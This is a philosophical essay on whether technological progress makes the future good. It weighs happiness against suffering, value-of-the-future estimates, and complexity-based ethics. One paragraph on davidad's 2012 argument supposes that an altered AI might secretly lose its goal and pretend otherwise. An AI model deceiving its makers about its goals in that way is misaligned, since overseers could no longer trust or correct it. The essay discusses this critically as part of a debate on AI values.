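The length of the future does not appear in either formula. Being a year ahead for a billion years is worth no more than being a year ahead for a thousand, if the first and last years are the same in both cases. The last row of the table matters to anyone who thinks that animal suffering already outweighs human happiness. If this year's value is negative, skipping it is good, even if the future then ends earlier.

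Bostrom's estimate belongs in the first row. He assumes that humanity has a natural deadline, as stars burn out and usable energy runs down, and that the value at the end will be astronomically high. On those assumptions, each second gained is worth a second of life across the whole supercluster. The gain disappears if humanity will destroy itself soon after discovering some invention, because faster progress also brings that invention sooner.

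Forethought lists the sun burning out, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as endings whose date is fixed regardless of progress. Nuclear war, running out of resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence would probably come sooner if progress were faster. It is therefore crucial which kind of ending humanity will have, and we can't learn this from historical evidence about living standards. People who argue for advancing progress usually avoid this question by treating the future as endless, so that there is always another, better year to bring forward.

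The result changes if faster progress helps humanity avoid a danger. For example, each year at the present stage might carry a small risk of extinction, which humanity would avoid by skipping that year. Ord accepts that an advance could then be good even if all later risks come sooner. Technology could also protect us from asteroids, but Forethought points out that natural extinction risks are small and that technology seems to have created larger ones.

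Ord also considers a permanent increase in the rate of progress. If progress is always 1% faster, humanity reaches in 1,000 years the stage it would have reached in 1,010. Suppose that the future would otherwise last 1,000 years, with an average value of 55 a year and a final value of 100 a year. If the end date is fixed, faster progress in effect replaces about 10 years at the average value with 10 years at the final value, for a gain of about 446. If faster progress brings the end forward in proportion, about 10 years at the average value are lost, for a loss of about 545. Unlike a one-off advance, a permanent speed-up matters more the longer the future lasts.

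He doubts that people have many chances to make such a change. Farming sped up later progress, but it began independently in at least five parts of the world, so a genius who invented it a century early would only have moved history forward by about a century. The phonetic alphabet seems to have appeared only once, so its inventors may have made a more lasting difference.

These points weaken the case for advancing every kind of progress at once, though they don't show that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better. It might be better to speed up vaccines and peaceful institutions while slowing down new weapons. But if some kinds of progress are good and progress as a whole is bad, the remaining kinds must be worse than average, and Forethought acknowledges that these might include much of science and technology.

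### How narrow is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most futures in which humanity survives and becomes technologically mature would fall far short of the best one, unless people deliberately aimed for it. They define the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the futures we might expect. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%.

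They illustrate the problem with a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted with this. According to several moral views, though, it could still miss most of what was possible:

- If value grows with the number of happy beings, a civilisation that fills a galaxy could be billions of times better than one that stays in its own solar system.
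- If only experiences matter, rich and varied lives may waste resources that could have produced much more bliss. If friendship and knowledge matter too, a future of pure bliss may lose almost everything.
- If digital minds have rights, owning them could be a great wrong, even if they enjoy their work.
- On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, spreading beyond the solar system would itself be a catastrophe.

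Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. Suppose there are five, such as population size and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.8 on all five has a value of 0.8⁵, or about a third of the maximum. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth has a value of 0. Technology may improve some of these scores, but it will not necessarily improve the treatment of beings who have no power.

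Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion depends heavily on how they measure value. They count the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than getting the other for certain. Most people would probably choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over that gamble, and even over one with much better odds. If that choice is right, common-sense utopia is already at least mostly great, and a mostly great future is not so hard to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not obvious, but reply that it is surprisingly hard to describe a plausible moral view on which a mostly great future is this easy to achieve.

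In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to discuss the essays in April 2026. One point from the discussion was that a small fraction of an enormous amount can still be a lot. Even if common-sense utopia had only a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best future, its inhabitants would be no less happy for that, and it would still be far better than the present. Some readers also rejected the idea of aiming for a single perfect future, which nobody can yet describe. A society that keeps improving might be a more useful goal.

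Even if very few possible futures are very good, people are also more likely to reach one if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet there are thousands of aeroplanes because engineers designed them to fly. Even if only some people want what is best, they might trade with the rest. Those who care about distant galaxies could let people who want only a comfortable life here keep the solar system, and both groups could get most of what they want.

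MacAskill once thought that, given survival, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them further. On any of these estimates, survival and advanced technology leave out most of what would make the future good.

### Happiness, suffering and an empty universe

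Technology also makes much worse futures possible. A civilisation that could run a billion happy minds on its computers could also run a billion minds in agony, and nobody in 1800 could have made that many minds suffer at once. Better technology therefore widens the range of possible futures in both directions, while an empty universe would still contain no happiness or suffering.

The table compares four futures in invented units. The last three columns show happiness minus suffering, happiness minus ten times suffering, and the result if only suffering counts.

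| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Suffering × 10 | Suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, with simple technology | 10 | 2 | +8 | −10 | −2 |
| Mature and well run | 1,000 | 50 | +950 | +500 | −50 |
| Mature and badly run | 200 | 800 | −600 | −7,800 | −800 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, the well-run mature civilisation is far better than the other three futures. It is still the best if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. If suffering counts twenty times as much, it is no better than a universe without life, and if only suffering counts, it is worse than the small civilisation. The four futures are not ranked by technology under any of these weightings, because the other mature civilisation always comes last.

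Two people can agree about what technology will do and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because they weigh suffering differently. Suppose humanity will end up with one of the two mature civilisations, and an optimist puts the chance of the bad one at 10%. If happiness and suffering count equally, the expected value is 0.9 × 950 − 0.1 × 600, or +795. If suffering counts ten times as much, the same forecast gives 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 7,800, or −330. The expected value turns negative when the chance of the bad outcome exceeds about 61% with equal weights, but only about 6% with the tenfold weight on suffering.

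There is also a lot of disagreement about the forecast. Here are some of the main considerations on each side:

| Reasons for optimism | Reasons for pessimism |
|---|---|
| People often try to create happiness for its own sake, and few want suffering for its own sake. | Much suffering is a side effect. Farmers want cheap meat and do not need the animals to suffer. |
| Health and violence have improved a great deal for humans. | The number of farmed animals has grown enormously. |
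| Agents can often protect their own interests by bargaining or leaving. | Many future minds may be small, strange and powerless. |
| Engineers might design minds that work well without feeling pain. | Someone could make threats by creating minds and torturing them. |

Optimists argue that a civilisation trying to produce as much happiness as possible might come close to the best future, whereas hardly anyone would try to produce the worst. This argument, which MacAskill relies on in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, has some force, but accidental suffering could still be very large. Wild animals also make it harder to decide what to compare the future with, because they would still exist if humans went extinct. An advanced civilisation could relieve their suffering, ignore it or spread it to other planets.

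Another dispute concerns how intense pleasure and pain can be. When people imagine the best and worst hours they could have, the worst often seems to outweigh the best. Evolution may explain this, since one serious injury can end an animal's chances of having more young, while one meal rarely matters as much. A mind designed from scratch need not have the same imbalance. If producing pleasure takes no more resources than producing pain, advanced technology might help to correct it.

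Overall estimates of the future's value vary widely. MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% is a small share of an enormous potential, but clearly above zero. A pessimist who scores the arguments on both sides and combines the scores in several ways can get a negative total about 70% of the time, and hardly ever a highly positive one. These numbers mostly summarise personal judgement, and the gap between them shows how little we can conclude about how good a future will be from the assumption that it is technologically advanced.

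### Would advanced civilisations have good values?

Advanced technology would be stronger evidence of a good long-run future if developing it made civilisations morally better. People who become wise enough to build starships might also become wise enough to treat everyone well, and might have machines to advise them. Technology would then indicate good values, even if it didn't guarantee them.

Forethought doubts that people would agree on what is good, even if they could reflect under fairly good conditions. Most people today agree that health and wealth are good, but these serve many different goals. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what they want can both support a malaria programme. With enough technology, one might choose an unchanging state of bliss and the other a life full of ambitious projects, and each might consider the other's choice a waste.

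Present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government began to punish it severely. In 1890 the Church's president announced that God had told him to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who start at the same place must still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

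The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy may not show that values improve as technology advances. We judge past values by our own, so any path that led to our values would look like progress to us. Slaves, workers and women also campaigned for their own rights, but chickens cannot do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. A machine adviser could correct factual mistakes, but people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions, or might not care about the machine's conclusions.

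davidad's confidence in 2012 rested partly on his view that nobody could attach an arbitrary goal to an intelligence. As evidence, he pointed out that people often fail to do what they have decided to do, which makes it hard to say what their goals even are. He thought intelligence was bound up with causing complex effects. A very intelligent machine would therefore do many complicated things, whatever its makers had told it to want.

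Nesov replied that even if goals and intelligence aren't separate in humans, they might be in other minds. Evolution rarely produces tidy designs, so the untidiness of human minds is only weak evidence about what engineers could build. Another contributor, JGWeissman, noted that people have used their intelligence for goals that evolution never prepared them for, such as playing chess and landing on the moon. But people may pursue such goals for the sake of older ones, such as status or curiosity, so these examples aren't decisive.

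davidad also argued that a clever paperclip maximiser would defeat itself. It would realise that a better mind might make more paperclips, and to find one, it would have to build altered versions of itself. But an altered version might secretly have lost interest in paperclips and be pretending otherwise. A careful machine would therefore refuse to build any, and AIs that evolved faster would overtake it.

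The argument describes a real difficulty, which human designers of AI also face. But it shows at most that such a machine would lose to its rivals, and a machine that got far enough ahead might have no rivals. It also doesn't show that the winners would have good values. The winners would be the AIs best at spreading, which could be indifferent to suffering or incapable of feeling anything.

Wei Dai raised Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex and fragile, so most ways of building a powerful AI would give it quite different values, even if the builders tried to avoid this. Greater intelligence would not fix the mistake and could make its effects worse. This objection doesn't rely on the claim that goals are separate from intelligence, and Wei Dai agreed that there were no good arguments yet for a strong version of that claim. The objection holds even if every intelligent machine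 has rich and complicated goals, because those goals could still be bad.

davidad accepted that future values would probably not be close to human ones. His doubt about our authority to judge them has some appeal, since earlier generations were confident about many things that we now find appalling. It would also prevent us from calling the future good, however. Someone who has no standing to condemn an advanced civilisation has no standing to praise it either, and davidad did rank advanced civilisations above less advanced ones.

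Yudkowsky had answered a similar worry in a passage that another reader, Paul Crowley, posted in the thread. He argued that letting future beings develop in their own way is itself something some humans value. Natural selection doesn't spare gazelles from dying in agony, and a machine with an arbitrary goal wouldn't aim to let others flourish. If we want a future open to many ways of life, we can't assume that one will appear if we stop trying to influence the future.

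Nesov added that even if every outcome is good, some may be better than others. If any advanced AI would create something of value, but one would create a thousand times as much as another, accepting whichever came first could be an enormous loss. Even someone who shared davidad's optimism would therefore have reason to compare AIs before building one.

### Would value grow without limit?

Conley's theorem does not give us a reason to expect a good future without knowing anything about its values. It would if it implied, as davidad argues, that the value of every future approaches either zero or infinity and that we can ignore the futures that approach zero.

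The mathematician Charles Conley studied systems whose states change continuously over time. The standard form of his theorem applies to a compact space of states. If a finite list of numbers describes each state, "compact" means the numbers stay within fixed limits and the space includes its own boundary. A closed disc is compact, but an endless line is not.

The theorem divides the system's states into two kinds. A state is "chain recurrent" if you can return to it by following the system's motion with occasional nudges, however small the nudges are required to be. These states include points where nothing changes and loops that repeat forever. From all other states, some continuous function of the state keeps decreasing as the system moves. The motion therefore consists of recurrent regions and one-way paths between them.

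On a compact space, every continuous function has a maximum, so if value is continuous, as davidad assumed, it can't grow without limit. This rules out the futures he wanted to keep, in which value does grow without limit. If every future had to approach zero or infinity, and infinity were impossible, every future would approach zero.

Value need not approach zero either, because the theorem allows recurrent motion. Suppose that civilisation goes through an endless cycle of growth and collapse, which we represent as a point moving around a circle. Let value be

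value = 1 + cos θ

where θ is the point's angle. Value rises to 2, falls to 0 and rises again forever, without approaching any limit. This fits all the assumptions about value, since it is continuous and never negative. It also fits the assumption that the only stable end states are worthless, because the cycle has no end state. The decreasing function in the theorem doesn't help, since nothing connects it with value.

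Mathematicians have extended Conley's theorem to some spaces that are not compact, where value could in principle grow forever. But it could also level off. Suppose that a civilisation keeps changing and never repeats itself, and that its value after t centuries is

value = t / (1 + t)

Its value is 0.5 after one century, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after ninety-nine. It approaches 1, which is neither zero nor infinity. Progress with diminishing benefits might look like this.

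The argument also fails if suffering can make value negative, because value could then fall without limit as well as rise. Even if we ignored the futures whose value approaches zero, some of the remaining futures would get worse forever, and there would be no reason to assume that ours was not one of them.

Two readers questioned davidad's choice to ignore futures that approach zero. Andy_McKenzie objected that davidad seemed to assume nobody can influence whether a future approaches zero or infinity. If people can, the futures that end badly are the ones they most need to think about. Viliam_Bur compared the argument to "quantum suicide", a thought experiment in which a gambler arranges to die in every branch of the universe where he loses, then counts only the branches where he survives.

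Lives can also matter without leaving the lasting trace that davidad required. By Ord's way of adding up value, a future in which ten billion people live happily for a million years is extremely valuable, even if the stars then go out and no record survives. davidad's rule would give no weight to that future, or to one in which ten billion people spent those million years in agony.

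## Is sophistication good in itself?

Someone could accept that technology guarantees neither happiness nor good values and still think a sophisticated universe is better than a simple one, even if nobody enjoys it. davidad seemed to believe this in 2012, when he called technological progress an intrinsic good, but he never argued for it at length. Vidal and Delahaye offer the most developed defence of a similar view. They value "organized complexity" rather than technology as such, and measure it by logical depth, roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description.

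### The ethics of organised complexity

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could use, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that could give a value to any object. They complain that an ethics centred on humans cannot say whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly discovered planet teeming with life. Their alternative is that a thing is worth more the harder it would be to rebuild. They draw three imperatives from this:

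1. *Preserve* the organised complexity that already exists, such as species, paintings and scientific knowledge. This includes things with no present use, since non-Euclidean geometry had none until physicists needed it for relativity.
2. *Augment* it by creating more.
3. *Recursively promote* it by supporting whatever preserves and augments it. A composer can write a piece, record it, found a library to keep recordings, or help a government raise taxes for libraries. Even the library's security system has value on this view, although it is not very complex itself.

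They use this one concept to explain why many different things matter. Killing a person destroys a unique product of genes, learning and experience. The last members of a species carry complexity that nobody could recover if they died. Works of art and scientific theories are valuable because of the thought that went into them.

An obvious objection is that people often enjoy simple things more. Vidal and Delahaye reply that you might rather read an airport novel than a difficult one by a Nobel prizewinner, but you might still save the prizewinner's if you had to destroy the last copy of one. This is a good example because it separates what we enjoy from what we think is worth keeping.

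Another of Vidal and Delahaye's examples fits usefulness better than depth. Nineteenth-century mathematicians built large tables of prime numbers. Vidal and Delahaye say that keeping these tables made sense at the time, but that it makes sense to delete them now because a computer can quickly recompute the numbers. The tables have become less useful to us, but their logical depth has not changed, because it depends on their contents and not on whether anyone owns a computer.

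They treat happiness as valuable mainly for its effects. They say pleasure and pain evolved to make animals survive and reproduce, and so preserve the organism's complexity. Happy people also find it easier to build skills and relationships. On this account, hurting someone is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structure.

Pleasure evolved, but that does not show that it matters only as a means. Our curiosity and taste for intricate music presumably evolved too, yet Vidal and Delahaye do not conclude that complexity matters only as a means.

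Some pain also does no lasting damage. Suppose a surgeon operates on a woman after giving her one drug that paralyses her and another that will erase her memory of the operation, but nothing for the pain. She is in agony for an hour, but afterwards she remembers nothing and heals normally. Most people would say the surgeon did something terrible to her. Someone who thinks pain is bad only because it damages complex structures would have trouble explaining why.

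Vidal and Delahaye do not always apply their measure strictly. They base their support for equal human rights on democracy and social efficiency instead of depth, so their argument supports equality only while equality is efficient. They apply the measure more strictly to governments, saying that we should prefer totalitarian societies if these turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity. They expect democracies to do better, because democracies seem more favourable to diversity, art and science. Even so, on their view, the suffering of a dictator's prisoners would not in itself be a reason to reject the dictatorship.

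Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that logical depth gives little guidance on everyday questions, such as whether to give to charity or torture an animal. Killing a neighbour might increase the world's depth or reduce it. Supporters can answer almost any counterexample by saying that nobody can foresee how depth will grow. Zenil compares this reply to a religious appeal to a plan we cannot see. He adds that if machines became more efficient than humans at producing depth, humans could become irrelevant.

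Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that consequences are hard to predict, but correctly point out that every theory that judges actions by their results has this problem. Still, the animal's pain is enough to give a hedonist a reason not to torture it, while someone who values depth must first show that the torture damages something complex.

### Unity, information and variety

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends mostly on its "degree of organic unity", which is higher when its parts are more varied and more tightly unified. A good symphony has a high degree of organic unity because it brings many different sounds together into one work, whereas the contents of a skip are varied but hardly unified.

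*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) explains how Nozick reached this view. People rank Newton's theory above Kepler's, which explains fewer things, and humans above worms. They also seem to prefer paintings that unify varied material. Nozick argued that organic unity best explains all these rankings. He hoped it would account for about 90% of the differences in intrinsic value, but he did not claim that nothing else has value.

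Nozick's theory also explains why complexity should be organised, since parts that do not work together contribute little. But as *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* points out, he gave little evidence that people's rankings follow organic unity. Some people's lives are probably more unified and varied than others', and it would be repugnant to conclude that those people are worth more. Pleasure also seems obviously good in itself, while organic unity does not.

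The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further. In his information ethics, everything that exists has some value as an informational object, even if that value is tiny and easily outweighed. Zenil lists Floridi's four principles: we should not cause entropy in the "infosphere" (Floridi's term for the whole environment of informational things), we should prevent it, we should remove it, and we should help informational things to flourish.

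Zenil objects that the amount of entropy depends on which features we choose to measure, and that reducing it can produce something trivial, such as a row of zeros. This objection only partly applies to Floridi, who uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or impoverishment of things, not the quantity physicists measure. But he then needs another way to tell which changes impoverish the world. Vidal and Delahaye offer logical depth as a more exact foundation.

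Some complex things seem worth getting rid of. Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, allows for this by asking us to perpetuate and enhance only what is "net positive". A complex system may not be worth keeping if it harms the complexity around it. This would explain why we should eradicate a virus that kills many people, but it gives us less reason to eradicate one that causes weeks of pain and no other harm.

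Heyman (2021), in *Information Utilitarianism*, keeps happiness as the goal but changes how we add it up. The worry is that a superintelligent utilitarian might design the happiest possible life and fill the universe with copies of it. Heyman would prevent this by counting the information in all happy experiences taken together, so that repeated experiences add little. One version of the proposal is

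value = (total intensity / total information counted separately) × joint information

Suppose there are 100 happy experiences, each with an intensity of 10 and 1,000 bits of information. Their total intensity is 1,000, and their information, counted separately, adds up to 100,000 bits. If the experiences have nothing in common, their joint information is also 100,000 bits, and their value is 1,000, as in ordinary utilitarianism. If they are identical, their joint information is only about 1,000 bits, so their value is about 10, the same as that of a single experience.

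This makes variety valuable without assigning value to a universe where nothing has feelings. But Heyman suggests measuring information by something like Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random data. An hour happily watching television static might then count for more than an hour happily watching a sunset.

The proposal also discounts repeated suffering. It implies that 100 people going through the same torture is about as bad as one person going through it. Heyman admits that this is hard to accept, since learning that someone else is suffering in a very similar way should not comfort a torture victim. We could apply the discount only to happiness, but we would need to explain why repetition makes joy less valuable without making pain less bad. One possible explanation is that variety is a separate good, which the universe of copies lacks.

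### Evolution and energy

The philosopher Herbert Spencer linked growing complexity with moral progress. He described evolution as a change from loose uniformity to ordered variety, which he saw in the formation of planets and the development of animals and societies. This ordered variety resembles Nozick's organic unity. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer argued that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. But he also thought that life is worth living only if it brings more pleasant than painful feeling.

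In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "more evolved" does not mean "better". If a biologist told us that a parasite had evolved an intricate way of controlling its host, we could still sensibly ask whether that was good. The biologist Thomas Huxley had made a similar point about "survival of the fittest". If the climate became cold enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens.

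Moore also noticed that Spencer appealed to pleasure. If pleasure is what makes conduct good, then being more evolved is at most a sign that conduct is good. A century later, Wei Dai raised much the same issue with davidad by asking whether technology was an end or a proxy.

Moore's objection shows that we cannot infer that complexity is good from the fact that evolution tends to produce it. It does not refute Vidal and Delahaye, who can claim that complexity is good without claiming that "good" means "complex". It also does not favour pleasure over complexity, because Moore made the same point against anyone who defines "good" as "pleasant".

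Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, depends more heavily on this kind of inference. This online movement began in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. Its founding posts describe life and intelligence as products of a thermodynamic tendency for matter to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy. They urge people to go along with this tendency by helping civilisation use more energy and become more intelligent. They give biological life no special priority. The movement combines its appeal to complexity with a political programme of building AI and other technologies quickly and opposing efforts to slow them down.

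If physics does favour such growth, that helps us predict the future, but it isn't a reason to welcome it. The thermodynamic argument also isn't specific to civilisation, since the Sun has no intelligence and releases about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Supporters of e/acc could drop the appeal to physics and say that they value growth and intelligence for their own sake. We would then need to examine what that implies in particular cases.

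### Changing one thing at a time

The table compares the verdicts of a hedonist with those of a believer who thinks that only sophistication is good in itself.

| Case | Believer in sophistication | Hedonist |
|---|---|---|
| Two futures with equal technology and unequal suffering | Equally good | The one with less suffering is better |
| An intricate torture machine | Better than empty space | Much worse than empty space |
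| A happy society that halts its technology | Worse than a miserable society that keeps advancing | Better than the miserable society |
| A rich ecosystem without minds | Better than bare rock | No better than bare rock |

Wei Dai asked davidad to consider two futures with equal technology. XiXiDu replied that it might be impossible to reduce suffering without giving up technology, and added a joke in which a masochist asks a sadist to hurt him and the sadist refuses. The joke fairly illustrates that the same treatment can be pleasant for one person and unpleasant for another. But Wei Dai's question was which future is better, assuming both are possible. If a billion people are in agony in one future and nobody is in agony in the other, someone who judges futures only by their technology must say that it does not matter which we choose.

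The believer could use suffering to break ties between equally sophisticated futures. That concedes that suffering matters in itself, but gives it almost no weight. A future with a billion people in agony would still rank above one without them if it had a slightly faster computer.

The reverse case is harder for the hedonist. Suppose two futures contain exactly the same pleasures and pains, but people in one have worked out how the universe began and can travel between stars, while people in the other have never wondered about the sky. The hedonist must call these futures equally good. Many people would prefer the first, though perhaps because they value knowledge or adventure rather than technology itself.

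Vidal and Delahaye could object to an ordinary torture machine because it injures its victims and prevents them from creating anything. But suppose a machine creates new minds, keeps them intact, and spends years calculating how to cause each of them as much pain as possible. Its victims would not otherwise exist, so it does not deprive the world of anything they might have made. The machine and its long calculations could have great logical depth. Anyone who thinks sophistication is good in itself would then have to count the machine as an improvement on empty space, which is a very good reason to reject that view.

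Nozick tried to avoid conclusions like this one. He said that a concentration camp may be highly organised but has no intrinsic value, because its purpose is to destroy organic unity. This helps with camps, and he might add that severe pain breaks up a person's life. But it implies that the pain is bad because it destroys unity, while the victims would probably say that the worst thing about the pain is how it feels.

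Hedonists who simply add up pleasure and pain have trouble with a different torture machine, one that broadcasts a victim's agony to viewers who enjoy it. Suppose the agony counts as −1 million and a billion viewers each get 0.01 units of pleasure. The viewers' pleasure adds up to 10 million, so the broadcast makes the world better on this view. Someone with a suffering-focused view can reject both machines.

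davidad said that the happy society that halts its technology would be the worse future. Someone who believes sophistication is good in itself must prefer a miserable society that keeps inventing things, and must explain to the happy people why they should give up their happiness for progress. A hedonist may also regret the halt, but only if further technology would have cured diseases or supported more happy people.

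Discovery can continue after technology stops advancing. A society might go on writing novels and proving theorems for a million years without building a better machine. Its organised complexity would keep growing, so Vidal and Delahaye would have much less to object to than davidad would. Some people will still feel that a society loses something when it stops discovering things. If imagining this society removes their sense of loss, they were probably worried about discovery rather than technology.

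An ecosystem without minds is the most difficult of the four cases for the hedonist. If an asteroid destroyed all life on a distant forested planet where nothing could feel and which nobody would ever visit, the hedonist would say that nothing of value had been lost. In a similar case, Moore compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. But he also thought that beauty had very little value unless someone was aware of it, and he later doubted that anything could be good without some consciousness.

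*Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses organic unity to defend the intrinsic value of nature, including ecosystems, populations and species. This supports the common feeling that the forests would be a real loss. But the same approach can have disturbing implications when nature competes with people. Suppose we can save a child or the last orchid of its species. The child is more complex, but she shares nearly all of her genes with billions of other people, while the orchid may carry genes that exist nowhere else. If only irreplaceable complexity counts, we might have to save the orchid. Vidal and Delahaye do not say this, but their theory does not clearly rule it out, since nobody can calculate the depth of the child or the orchid.

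### One good among several

We can avoid the worst of these results by treating complexity as one good among others. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends this kind of pluralism in *Value Theory* (2014). He argues that we have no persuasive reason to expect the truth about value to be simple. Unifying different values makes a theory more attractive, but not if the theory ignores things that seem clearly valuable. A pluralist can say both that the surgeon's patient suffered something bad and that the forests are worth keeping.

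Complexity might also matter only in combination with something else, such as happiness. Moore observed that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka distinguishes two interpretations of this idea. Moore thought the parts keep their value and the whole can have additional value, while Korsgaard thinks the parts themselves can change in value when combined.

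Suppose a simple happy life is worth 10 and a more complex, equally happy one is worth 15. Moore could say that the happiness is still worth 10 and that combining it with complexity adds 5. On Korsgaard's interpretation, the complexity could be worth nothing by itself but 5 in a happy life. Either way, the torture machine's complexity need not make it any better, because there is no happiness to combine with the complexity.

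The mixed view also has to say how much complexity counts against suffering. Suppose that one future is advanced and cruel, with 100 units of happiness, 500 of suffering and 10,000 of complexity. Another is modest and kind, with 100 of happiness, 10 of suffering and 100 of complexity. Here are three ways to score them:

| Rule | Advanced and cruel | Modest and kind |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness − suffering + 0.1 × complexity | +600 | +100 |
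| The same, but complexity can add at most 50 | −350 | +100 |
| Complexity only makes happiness worth more (by 50% in the cruel future and 1% in the kind one) | −350 | +91 |

The first rule gives complexity a small weight, but the cruel future has so much complexity that it still ranks well above the other, and would even if its suffering nearly doubled. A smaller weight would only delay the problem, because a civilisation that spread across galaxies could keep adding complexity until it outweighed any fixed amount of suffering. The second rule avoids this by limiting how much complexity can count, and the third by giving complexity no value without happiness.

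Neither Vidal and Delahaye nor Nozick tells us how to choose the weight. Logical depth is measured in computing time, and nobody knows how many hours of computing would make up for an hour of pain. Nozick thought that we often cannot compare the organic unity of things as different as a painting and an animal, so he would not expect an exact exchange rate. Zenil suggests using increases in depth as a general long-term direction and more practical principles for everyday decisions. That may help someone deciding whether to fund a museum, but it does not settle what to do when increasing depth in the long term requires a great deal of suffering.

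We can roughly estimate how much complexity matters in itself by asking what we would sacrifice for it if nobody would ever enjoy it. Many people might accept a stranger's night of toothache to save the forests on the distant planet, but far fewer would accept a lifetime of torture for that stranger. Someone who would accept the toothache but not the torture thinks that complexity has some value of its own, but not enough to justify extreme suffering. On a suffering-focused view, even a galaxy of such forests might not justify the torture.
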